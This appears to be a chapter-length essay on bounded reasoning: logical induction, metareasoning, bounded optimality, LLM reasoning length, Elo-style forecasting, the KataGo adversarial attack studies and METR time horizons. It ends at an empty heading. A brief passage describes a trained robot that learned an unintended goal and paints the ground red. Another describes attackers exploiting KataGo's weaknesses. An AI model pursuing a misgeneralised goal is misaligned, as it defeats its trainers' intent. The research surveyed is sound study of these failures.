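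The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who breaks them. If someone will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and 60 cents for one on tails, a bookmaker can sell them both and be certain to make 20 cents, a set of bets philosophers call a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows a particular digit of π can also make a certain profit from someone who prices each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents. The only protection is to know the digit, so by this argument, even the sensible price of 10 cents is irrational. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules for reasoners who don't know all of logic.

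### A market in sentences

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced the all-knowing bookmaker with bookmakers who have limited computing time. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

In logical induction, a reasoner puts a price between $0 and $1 on mathematical sentences and revises its prices every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems. On day $n$, for example, it might output every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

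A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices. Its computing time on day $n$ must be at most some fixed power of $n$ (polynomial time). To value its shares before the proofs arrive, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Call each such labelling a plausible world. A trader exploits the market if the set

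$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. $T_i$ stands for the trades of day $i$, and $W(\cdot)$ is what they are worth in world $W$, after subtracting what they cost. The trader then risks a bounded sum and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

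Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $4.50 at risk and is $500 ahead by day 1,000, so the price can't stay at 50 cents.

Plausible worlds also matter for sentences that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proof, its prices would reflect provability, so an unprovable sentence and its unprovable negation would both be worth nothing. In every plausible world exactly one of them is true, so together they are worth $1. If their prices add to 50 cents, a trader can buy both and gain 50 cents without a proof of either.

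### How the algorithm finds its prices

The prices and the traders' orders depend on each other, which can cause a problem when a sentence refers to its own price. If a sentence amounts to "this sentence's price is below 50 cents", a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, and no price would stop it from trading. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

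Take a single trader first. Let $p(\phi)$ be the price of sentence $\phi$, and let $T(p)[\phi]$ be the number of shares the trader buys at prices $p$, with a negative number for sales. The algorithm looks for prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged:

$$p(\phi)\;\longmapsto\;\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\phi)+T(p)[\phi])\big)$$

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. For example, if the trader's order is 0.3 minus the price, the unchanged price is 30 cents. At unchanged prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world. The algorithm finds approximate prices by trial and error, close enough that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, and less than $1 in total.

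The algorithm handles all traders at once by merging them into one firm. It lists every polynomial-time trader and pairs each one with every whole-dollar budget $b$, scaling down any order that could lose more than the budget. The firm copies the orders of trader $k$ with budget $b$ at a scale of $2^{-k-b}$, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader could gain without limit, the firm would too, but the prices keep the firm's gain below $1, so no trader exploits the market.

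### The digits of π on the market

On day $n$, the market prices sentence $n$, which states that the digit of π at position $10^n$ is a 7. Writing the sentence is easy, but the known methods for finding the digit take far longer than a trader has. Suppose that no quick method does better than guessing and that one in ten of these digits is a 7. If the market prices these sentences at anything but 10 cents, a trader can profit by betting on that frequency.

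| Price | Profitable trade | Average profit per share | Settled bets needed to double its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | Sell | 40 cents | 2 |
| 20 cents | Sell | 10 cents | 19 |
| 11 cents | Sell | 1 cent | 1,320 |
| 10 cents | None | 0 | Never |
| 5 cents | Buy | 5 cents | 34 |

The last column assumes that the trader stakes the best fraction of its money each time, so it can never lose more than it started with. As the trader grows richer, its orders grow until they move the price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ tends to 10 cents if the digits are unpredictable to efficient traders. When deduction reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to 0 or 100 cents.

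The doubling times come from log loss, since the trader's money doubles for each bit by which the market's log loss exceeds that of a constant 10% forecast. The scale of the firm's copies also limits how rich a trader can become. With a budget of $1, trader $k$ can't gain more than $3 \times 2^{k+1}$ dollars, because otherwise the firm would gain more than $1. The market's total excess log loss on this trader's settled bets is therefore at most about $k+3$ bits.

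In practice, this guarantee is much weaker than the similar one for a Bayesian mixture. The number $k$ is a position in a list, and a program only 30 bits long may be the billionth entry. (Weights based on description length would improve this, since the proof works with any weights that have a finite sum.) The wait for results weakens the guarantee even more. Suppose a trader's bet on day $n$ is on the digit at position $10^n$, which takes until day $10^n$ to settle. If the trader makes one bet at a time, it bets on day 1, day 10 and day $10^{10}$, and the third result arrives on a day whose number has ten billion digits. It can hold many bets at once, but they must all fit within its budget, which can't grow until results come in.

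### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share each time it fell below 40 and sell it each time it rose above 60, gaining at least 20 cents a round. Because the trader would never hold more than one share, it would never risk more than 40 cents, yet its gains would grow without bound, which the criterion rules out. The full proof keeps the trader's orders continuous by making them grow gradually as the price moves. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

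More usefully, the prices can become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and each run takes vastly longer than the last. As $n$ grows, the price on day $n$ of "run $n$ prints 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, even though day $n$ comes long before anyone could finish that run. The prices of the three individual outcomes also approach a total of $1, even while nobody can tell which one will occur. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

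Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. If infinitely many sentences in an efficiently generated list are priced near 80 cents, and the share of them that are true settles down, it settles near 80%. But the share may never settle. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and one unpredictable digit per group determines whether all its sentences are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but the latest group always makes up about 90% of the list, so the share of true sentences is far from 50% at the end of almost every group. A good reasoner can therefore have a bad record when its questions are closely related, which makes it hard to judge such a reasoner by its record.

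The sentences can describe the market itself. For each day $n$, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 80 cents. As $n$ grows, the day-$n$ price of that day's sentence tends to 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Today's prices also come to match the market's current expectation of its later prices. If the expected price of a conjecture next year is high, its price today is high too.

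For any computable limit, even one that grows extremely fast with $n$, a logical inductor that works with the standard axioms of arithmetic becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than that limit. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this is unimpressive on its own, because a program that trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction would do the same. But logical inductors also learn to distrust inconsistent theories before anyone finds the contradictions, if an efficient program can list the theories. They never become certain that arithmetic is consistent in general. Their confidence that there are no short proofs of a contradiction is weaker than a proof, but it is relevant to the difficulty an agent has in proving things about its successor.

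### Long-run guarantees and early prices

All these properties hold only in the limit, and the criterion allows any prices on any finite number of days. One can set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on each of the first trillion days, and it will still be a logical inductor. Early prices need not be even roughly coherent. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, "A and B" has a price of 12 cents on day 17 while B alone has a price of 1 cent, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200%.

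A logical inductor always corrects such errors in the end, but this doesn't help a user who has to rely on a price today, because the criterion doesn't indicate whether the correction has happened yet. This severely limits what one can certify before a hard task. The theorems cover every list of sentences that an efficient program can write, but they don't cover the price of any particular sentence on any particular day.

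The algorithm also takes far too long to run. If the firm trades in only 20 sentences and the search tries prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ sets of prices, each with a million combinations of truth values to check. At 10¹² checks a second, the full search would take about 4 × 10²⁶ years. And the prices have to become more exact every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

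A better search would help, but no polynomial-time program can compute a logical inductor's prices. As with the speed priors, an opponent could run the same program and use its output to beat the market, in this case by betting on sentences that refer to their own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could instead give the traders less time, for example only $n^2$ steps, which would make the market faster but let it learn fewer patterns.

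### Solomonoff induction and later work

Logical induction can also predict data from the world. One adds symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ for the digits of a sequence, about which the axioms say nothing, and reads the forecast from the prices. The final prices dominate Solomonoff's prior $M$:

$$P_\infty(x)\;>\;C\cdot M(x)\quad\text{for every finite string } x$$

where $C$ is a positive constant, so the total log loss of the final prices exceeds that of $M$ by at most a constant. Solomonoff's prior doesn't dominate the final prices in return. They give positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of deciding every sentence of arithmetic, and Solomonoff's prior gives that set none.

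Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that logical inductors perform universal induction "given enough time to think". The time needed is infinite, because the theorem concerns only the limiting prices. Like Solomonoff's predictions, these prices are only limit-computable.

Traders have one advantage over the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture, because a trader can bet on a single pattern and ignore the rest, while a hypothesis must give a probability to everything that happens. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's partly patterned sequence, for example, a trader could bet on only the repeated bits.

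Recent work suggests that some of the limits would apply to any method. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study ways of assigning coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. They show that under one natural condition, which gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. The most natural weaker condition, based on what is provable, makes them definable but still not computable. A logical inductor is consistent with these results because its prices are computable each day but fully coherent only in the limit.

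*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) constructs an efficient counterpart to Solomonoff's predictor for sequences that efficient randomized programs can generate. The new predictor's guarantee depends on an assumption about computational complexity. It isn't a faster logical inductor, because it extrapolates sequences of symbols and doesn't assign probabilities to unproved sentences.

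*Math for AI safety* (2026) proposes a use for the original criterion. Some theoretical agents cooperate with another program only if they can prove, within a fixed budget, that it will cooperate too. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the other program cooperating and revise it while the search for a proof continued. The agent would still need that probability to be accurate by the time it had to act, which the criterion doesn't ensure.

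Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open how to choose what to think about. Their algorithm sets prices for whatever sentences the traders bet on, whether or not a decision depends on them. A machine with an hour to decide whether to buy the ticket on π should use that hour for the calculations most likely to change its decision.

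## Choosing how long to think: metareasoning and bounded optimality

Cox's theorem and a similar one by Bruno de Finetti support probability theory as a guide for reasoners with unlimited computing power. On a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Ben Goertzel asked whether it is still the best guide for a machine with limited computing power. Specifically, he asked whether, among all systems with equal resources, the most intelligent would be the one whose reasoning comes closest to probability theory.

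Yudkowsky replied that this holds only in rare circumstances. A programmer who knows the task is Sudoku should write a Sudoku solver, and one who already knows the solution should write a program that prints it. The best use of computing power therefore depends on what the programmer knows. Yudkowsky thought that a program that reasons with probabilities is useful when the programmer knows part of the environment's structure, is very uncertain about the rest, and expects the rest to have structure too. The programmer needs the known part to give the program a goal. For example, nobody can tell a program to feed hungry children without some way of recognising children.

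Whether a program should learn depends on what its programmer already knows. Suppose a program has to guess 100 binary digits, one at a time. If the programmer knows that 90% of them will be 1s, "always guess 1" gets 90 right on average, and learning could only waste time. If the programmer knows that one digit comes up 90% of the time, but not which, "always guess 1" gets 50 right on average. A program that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, which is the best guess under Bayes' rule here, gets about 89. If the digits are fair coin tosses, every program gets 50 on average, so counting the digits doesn't help.

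This case is easy because the programmer knows what kind of pattern to look for. Yudkowsky said he had tried in 2006 to justify using probabilities for unknown kinds of structure, and failed. The argument seemed to need a fairly sophisticated mind, and he didn't know how to specify some of its parts. He suggested starting with the expected benefit of standard priors on plausible problems. He doubted anyone could do the calculation for Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, but thought it might be possible for Levin search.

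Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, argues that the theorems show only that some probabilistic model fits any reasoner who meets their conditions. They don't show that the model is useful, so they can't show that probability suits a particular task. Goertzel's design at the time, Novamente, used probability theory for reasoning about facts, but evolutionary learning for skills and a simulated economy for dividing its attention.

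### The value of a calculation

A reasoner with limited time has to choose what to calculate as well as what to do. Choosing what to calculate is called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a calculation like any other action, with a benefit and a cost. The value of a calculation $c$ is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=E\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b_c)\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\text{cost}(c)$$

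where $b$ stands for the reasoner's present beliefs, $b_c$ for its beliefs after the calculation, and $U(a\mid b)$ for the expected value of action $a$ given beliefs $b$. The first term is an average over the possible results of the calculation.

A machine can buy the ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is a 7, which it considers 10% likely. It could calculate the digit before deciding whether to buy.

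| Price of ticket | Best choice without calculating | Expected gain without calculating | Expected gain after calculating | Most the calculation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Buy | 9 cents | 9.9 cents | 0.9 cents |
| 5 cents | Buy | 5 cents | 9.5 cents | 4.5 cents |
| 10 cents | Either | 0 | 9 cents | 9 cents |
| 50 cents | Don't buy | 0 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 95 cents | Don't buy | 0 | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |

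The machine is equally uncertain about the digit in every row, but the calculation is worth ten times as much at 10 cents as at 1 cent. The calculation helps only when it changes the decision, and the gain is largest when the machine starts with no preference.

A machine that evaluates one calculation at a time can choose badly. Suppose finding the digit takes two steps that cost 1 cent each, and the first step alone reveals nothing. At a price of 5 cents, both steps together are worth 2.5 cents after costs, but the first step alone is worth −1 cent, so a machine that looks only one step ahead would never start. If it instead valued each step as though that step would reveal everything, it would start too many calculations. Choosing calculations optimally is itself intractable, so *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents an algorithm that learns to estimate a value between these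 two extremes.

Using the formula leads to a regress. The machine must estimate how each possible calculation would change its beliefs, which takes time. Working out whether that estimate is worth making also takes time, and so on. In practice, programmers end the regress with a rule that takes little computation, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a chess program looks. Such rules often work well, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are the best.

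### Choosing a program instead of a calculation

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by optimising the whole program instead of each decision. They compare four standards:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at once, which is impossible if finding that action takes time.
- A calculatively rational agent finds the action that was best when it started thinking. In chess this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
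- A metalevel rational agent chooses the best possible calculations for each decision, but this choice is often harder than the original problem.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program available for its machine and its environment.

The last standard has an exact definition:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}\ \sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

$M$ is the machine, and $\mathcal L_M$ is the finite set of programs it can run. The designer gives each environment $E$ a probability $p(E)$. $V(l,M,E)$ is the value of the outcome when $M$ runs program $l$ in $E$, so it includes any loss from thinking too long. Because $\mathcal L_M$ is finite, at least one program in it has the highest expected value. For instance, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess,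 though Russell and Subramanian do not say which.

The definition doesn't require the best program to have beliefs or probabilities. This answers Goertzel's question in principle, since the best program may reason like a Bayesian in one environment and follow a short list of rules in another. The definition also makes Yudkowsky's point precise, because $p(E)$ represents what the designer knows. For example, if $p(E)$ puts all the probability on one Sudoku puzzle, the best program can just print the solution.

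The designer now has to do the search that the machine avoids. This is often worthwhile, because the designer can spend months on a search whose result is used in millions of later decisions. Amortised inference with neural networks also does more computation in advance so that less is needed later. But nobody can search all the programs that fit into eight megabytes, so Russell and Subramanian proved their results for a much smaller class.

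### Sorting the mail

Their example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It can choose among neural networks, some fast and some more accurate. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the present one, so on each arrival it acts on the answer of the best network that has finished.

Suppose a letter-sorting machine has a fast network that takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The fast network alone sorts 54% of letters correctly, and the slow one alone sorts 66.5%. Running the fast network and then the slow one raises this to 75%, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the next letter comes early. If the machine knew exactly when the next letter would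 come, the best program would run only the most accurate network that could finish in time.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 networks. Running the networks only in order of increasing accuracy still leaves about a trillion possible programs, but their algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the letters' arrival times became less regular.

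They also allow for a designer who must learn how good the networks are from past letters. Suppose each learned network's accuracy is within 2 percentage points of that of the best possible network with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is within 1 point of the true value. The resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 4 points. This bound holds even if no available network is perfect, so it tolerates misspecification, but future letters have to resemble past ones.

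This guarantee is unusually useful because it covers a program that a real machine can run, and a designer can calculate it in advance. However, it concerns only average performance, which can hide failures in rare cases. The standard is also relative, because the best program a small machine can run may still do badly at a hard task.

### Allowing for a faster machine

For larger classes of programs, exact bounded optimality is usually too much to ask. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a constant $k$ such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

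$$V^*(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n)\quad\text{for every program } l'$$

Here $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$, and $V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$. Such a program may do worse than other programs on the same machine, but speeding up the machine by a fixed factor $k$ makes up the difference.

Their main theorem concerns a program that doesn't know its deadline. Suppose a designer has the best program for each known deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The universal program runs these in turn until it receives a signal that time is up. If the signal comes after five seconds, the best five-second program would have been ideal. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has by then finished the first four programs, since 15 seconds of work take only 3.75 seconds. The last of these was the best for an eight-second deadline, so it does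 at least as well as any five-second program. The same argument works for every deadline, so a machine four times as fast is always enough to match the best program for the actual deadline.

If no signal stops the program and time costs money, the program needs a target for how good an answer must be, as in Simon's satisficing, to determine when to stop.

The factor of four is small because the designer has supplied the best program for every deadline. If those programs are only asymptotically optimal, their constants multiply the four. The definition of asymptotic bounded optimality allows any constant $k$, so it includes Levin search, with its enormous constant, on problems that have a fastest program and easily checked answers. Asymptotic bounded optimality is therefore reassuring only when someone has shown that $k$ is small.

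### How many samples to take

People often seem to think less than a good Bayesian should. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which more than 100 people learned to sort items into two categories and then sorted new ones. The group's average answers closely matched the Bayesian mixture over possible sorting rules, but individual answers did not. Each person seemed to have drawn one rule or a few from the posterior and ignored the rest. Vul and colleagues asked whether reasoning from so few samples might be the best use of limited time. Critics had argued that it is different in kind from Bayesian reasoning.

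Suppose there are two options, and the better one is right with probability $p$. The reasoner draws samples from the posterior, each of which favours the better option with probability $p$, and follows the majority. If the majority favours the better option with probability $q$, the reasoner is right with probability

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.7$ and one sample, this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Three samples raise it to about 61%, and unlimited samples to only 70%.

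The next table also takes time into account. Each sample takes one second, and the reasoner then needs either 20 or 100 seconds to act before it can start the next decision.

| Samples | Correct | Correct decisions per hour, 20-second actions | Correct decisions per hour, 100-second actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 58.0% | 99.4 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 96.0 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 91.4 | 21.8 |
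| 7 | 65.0% | 86.6 | 21.9 |
| 9 | 66.0% | 82.0 | 21.8 |

For 20-second actions, one sample is best, because the time further samples would take is better used on the next decision. For 100-second actions, seven are best, though three do almost as well. For actions shorter than about six seconds, it is best to guess without sampling.

A real reasoner doesn't know $p$ in advance, so Vul and colleagues average over all values of $p$, treating them as equally likely. When a mistake loses as much as a success gains, one sample is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. They also tried rules that stop early when the samples agree, and these used almost the same number of samples on average.

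The result depends on the stakes. In the 20-second case above, the best number of samples rises from one to seven if each mistake cancels one success. Vul and colleagues do not consider payoffs that include a rare disaster. With such payoffs, a reasoner that takes few samples can miss the danger, as MC-AIXI's planner can in the Tiger problem.

Their argument also assumes that people can draw each sample from the right posterior in a fixed amount of time. Kwisthout and colleagues' objection that even approximate Bayesian inference is generally intractable applies to that assumption, because even a single sample may take a very long time to produce.

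### How well language models set their own reasoning length

Reasoning models are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes time and costs money, so Russell and Wefald's problem of choosing how long to think arises with every question. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) addressed this problem by training models with a reward based on the value of computation.

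The best length varies a lot between questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested the model R1-32B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level and 7,500 at the hardest. When the researchers didn't control the length, accuracy was 54% for answers of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% for answers of 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they did control it, which suggests that the drop didn't happen only because harder problems lead to longer answers.

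Models often keep reasoning after reaching the right answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) located the first step at which the correct answer appeared and found that, for every model tested, more than half of the samples contained a significant number of ineffective steps. More capable models were not substantially better. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty by the shortest stretch of reasoning that is enough for the model to answer correctly. Both measures can only be applied in hindsight, because they require the correct answer, which the model doesn't have while it is reasoning. If a model's first answer has a good chance of being wrong, checking it is worth the extra computation, even if the answer turns out to be right.

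Long failed attempts are harder to justify. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six reasoning models. On visual puzzles, the models tended to write more on those that took people longer, though the correlation was weak. When people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. The models' failed attempts were about twice as long as their successful ones, partly because harder puzzles produce both more text and more failures. The difference between people and models remained when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the study didn't test how a single model's attempts at the same puzzle vary. The pattern was less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors.

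Giving up early on a question helps only if the time saved has another use, which may not be the case for a model that answers one question at a time. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) therefore gave models a whole exam with a shared budget of tokens and a visible point value for each question. If enough tokens remain for only one more question, a model should choose a 60% chance at ten points, worth 6 points on average, over a 90% chance at one point, worth 0.9. The paper concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computing in this way. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), which reviews research on the value of computation, also reports that point values have only a weak effect on how reasoning models divide a budget.

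Extra tokens matter most on questions that a model sometimes gets right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that answer length made little difference on easy questions, where accuracy was high, or on the hardest ones, where it stayed low. On questions in between, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the model's correct answers. To use its token budget well, a model must therefore distinguish difficult questions from hopeless ones before using many tokens on either.

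Training can improve these choices. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the model in *When2Think* (2026) used 2,276 fewer tokens than R1-Distill without losing accuracy. For comparison, R1-Distill averaged 1,199 tokens per problem at the easiest level. On problems altered to mislead it, the trained model wrote more, and its accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points.

*Settle* (2026) trains a model to decide when to stop reasoning. The researchers cut completed reasoning short at successive points, ask the model for its answer at each, and find where the answer stops changing. They then train the model to stop at such points, judging only from what it has written so far. This balanced accuracy and computation better than the other stopping methods they tested.

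These studies mostly used open models from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. As in the mail sorter, most of the work of deciding when to stop happens in advance, during training, and the result depends on new problems resembling the training problems. On an unfamiliar problem, a model may keep repeating the same mistake, and a rule that ends the reasoning once the answer is stable would then end it too soon.

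## Predicting results on hard tasks: chess, Go and long software tasks

People who can't follow a system's reasoning may still be able to predict whether it will succeed. Wilson relied on this in 2005 when he asked for a proof about an AGI's goals and accepted that its actions would be surprising. Yudkowsky sets out the argument in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences.

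Yudkowsky imagines a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell them apart by their moves. To predict either player's move, he could only guess the one that he thinks is best, so he would make the same prediction for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, where he gives more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won.

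In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if they had set out from another district. To make this prediction, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

Log loss shows how different predicting a chess game's moves is from predicting its winner. A uniform guess among 30 legal moves has a log loss of about 5 bits per move, or about 200 bits for one player's moves in a 40-move game. A forecast that gives the stronger player a 91% chance of winning has a log loss of 0.14 bits if that player wins.

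In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody, even someone who knows its goals, can predict every action of a system more intelligent than people. But he accepts that people can often predict the outcome. For instance, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know what it would play on each turn, only that it would try to win.

### Elo ratings

Chess organisations make such forecasts with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

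$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The expected score isn't quite the chance of winning, since a player who wins 82% of games and draws the rest also scores 0.91. With a 400-point difference, no draws and independent games, the weaker player would win a ten-game match about once in 12,000 attempts.

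The formula calculates ratings only from past results and contains no information about chess. Each new result changes the ratings. Under a common setting, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

### When the goal is in doubt

To predict a result from a rating, one needs to know the player's goal, have a record of the player's skill, and expect the new game to resemble the recorded ones. The rules of chess define winning, and players normally want to win. But a grandmaster who has taken a bribe to lose will probably lose, and one could not predict this from the rating.

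Outside games, an AI system's goal is often uncertain. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the argument that nobody needs to predict the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, because it is enough to know that it aims to win. They reply that, for most AI systems, this argument assumes what it needs to show.

A system's goal may be just a summary of how it tends to behave, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that we would then have to predict the behaviour to know the goal. If the system instead learned its goal in training, it may not have learned the intended one. They describe a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but it has learned to prefer red floors, and when it gets red paint it paints the ground. They grant that knowing the goal would solve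 the problem if engineers had written it directly into the system, but they see no sign that the leading kinds of AI will have such goals.

The objection about circularity goes too far, because past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour. The labyrinth example is a stronger objection. If both goals lead the robot to the red square whenever it has no paint, successful runs without paint in the same labyrinths don't change the prior odds between the goals, however many there are.

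### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The goal is clear, and the best programs have played far more games than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how reliable KataGo is against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

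Researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although most amateurs could beat the attacker.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This win looks like a technicality because it depends on the scoring rules used for computer Go, so Wang and colleagues changed KataGo to pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The altered version was about as strong as the original.

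A new attacker trained against this version exploited a different weakness, getting KataGo to leave a large ring of its own stones open to capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the altered KataGo when KataGo did no search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of games against the original KataGo even when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help.

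No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A 97% win rate puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. Suppose an amateur beats the attacker in ten games out of eleven, which implies a lead of another 400 points. These ratings would put the amateur 1,000 points above KataGo, with an expected score of 0.997 against it, but the amateur would almost certainly lose. Elo ratings measure strength with a single number, so they can't represent a cycle of three players in which each usually beats the next. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players improve.

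KataGo's average strength therefore didn't guarantee that it would play well in unusual positions. It developed this weakness through ordinary training, while Li and Teng deliberately built one into their predictor. Self-play probably removed the weaknesses that came up often, but strong players may rarely create the positions the attacker aims for.

The weakness has been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues report that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested broader defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

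Despite these experiments, KataGo's record is still a good guide to its results against ordinary opponents, and the attacker needed a copy of KataGo to practise on. But the record is little help in predicting results against an opponent that looks for weaknesses, or in any other situation that leads to positions unlike those in past games.

### Software tasks in place of opponents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well AI models complete software tasks of different lengths. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

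As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR calculates success rates on each task and fits a logistic curve to them. The curve has this form:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with tasks as the opponents. If $\beta$ is 1, a task ten times as long as the horizon is equivalent to an opponent with a 400-point lead. For a model with a horizon of 4 hours, the curve gives these forecasts:

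| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Like a rating, the curve predicts success without predicting how the model will do the task. A user who needs 99% reliability would have to use the model only for tasks of up to about two and a half minutes. That estimate assumes the curve is accurate so far from its midpoint, but METR's graph shows horizons only for 50% and 80% success.

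### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

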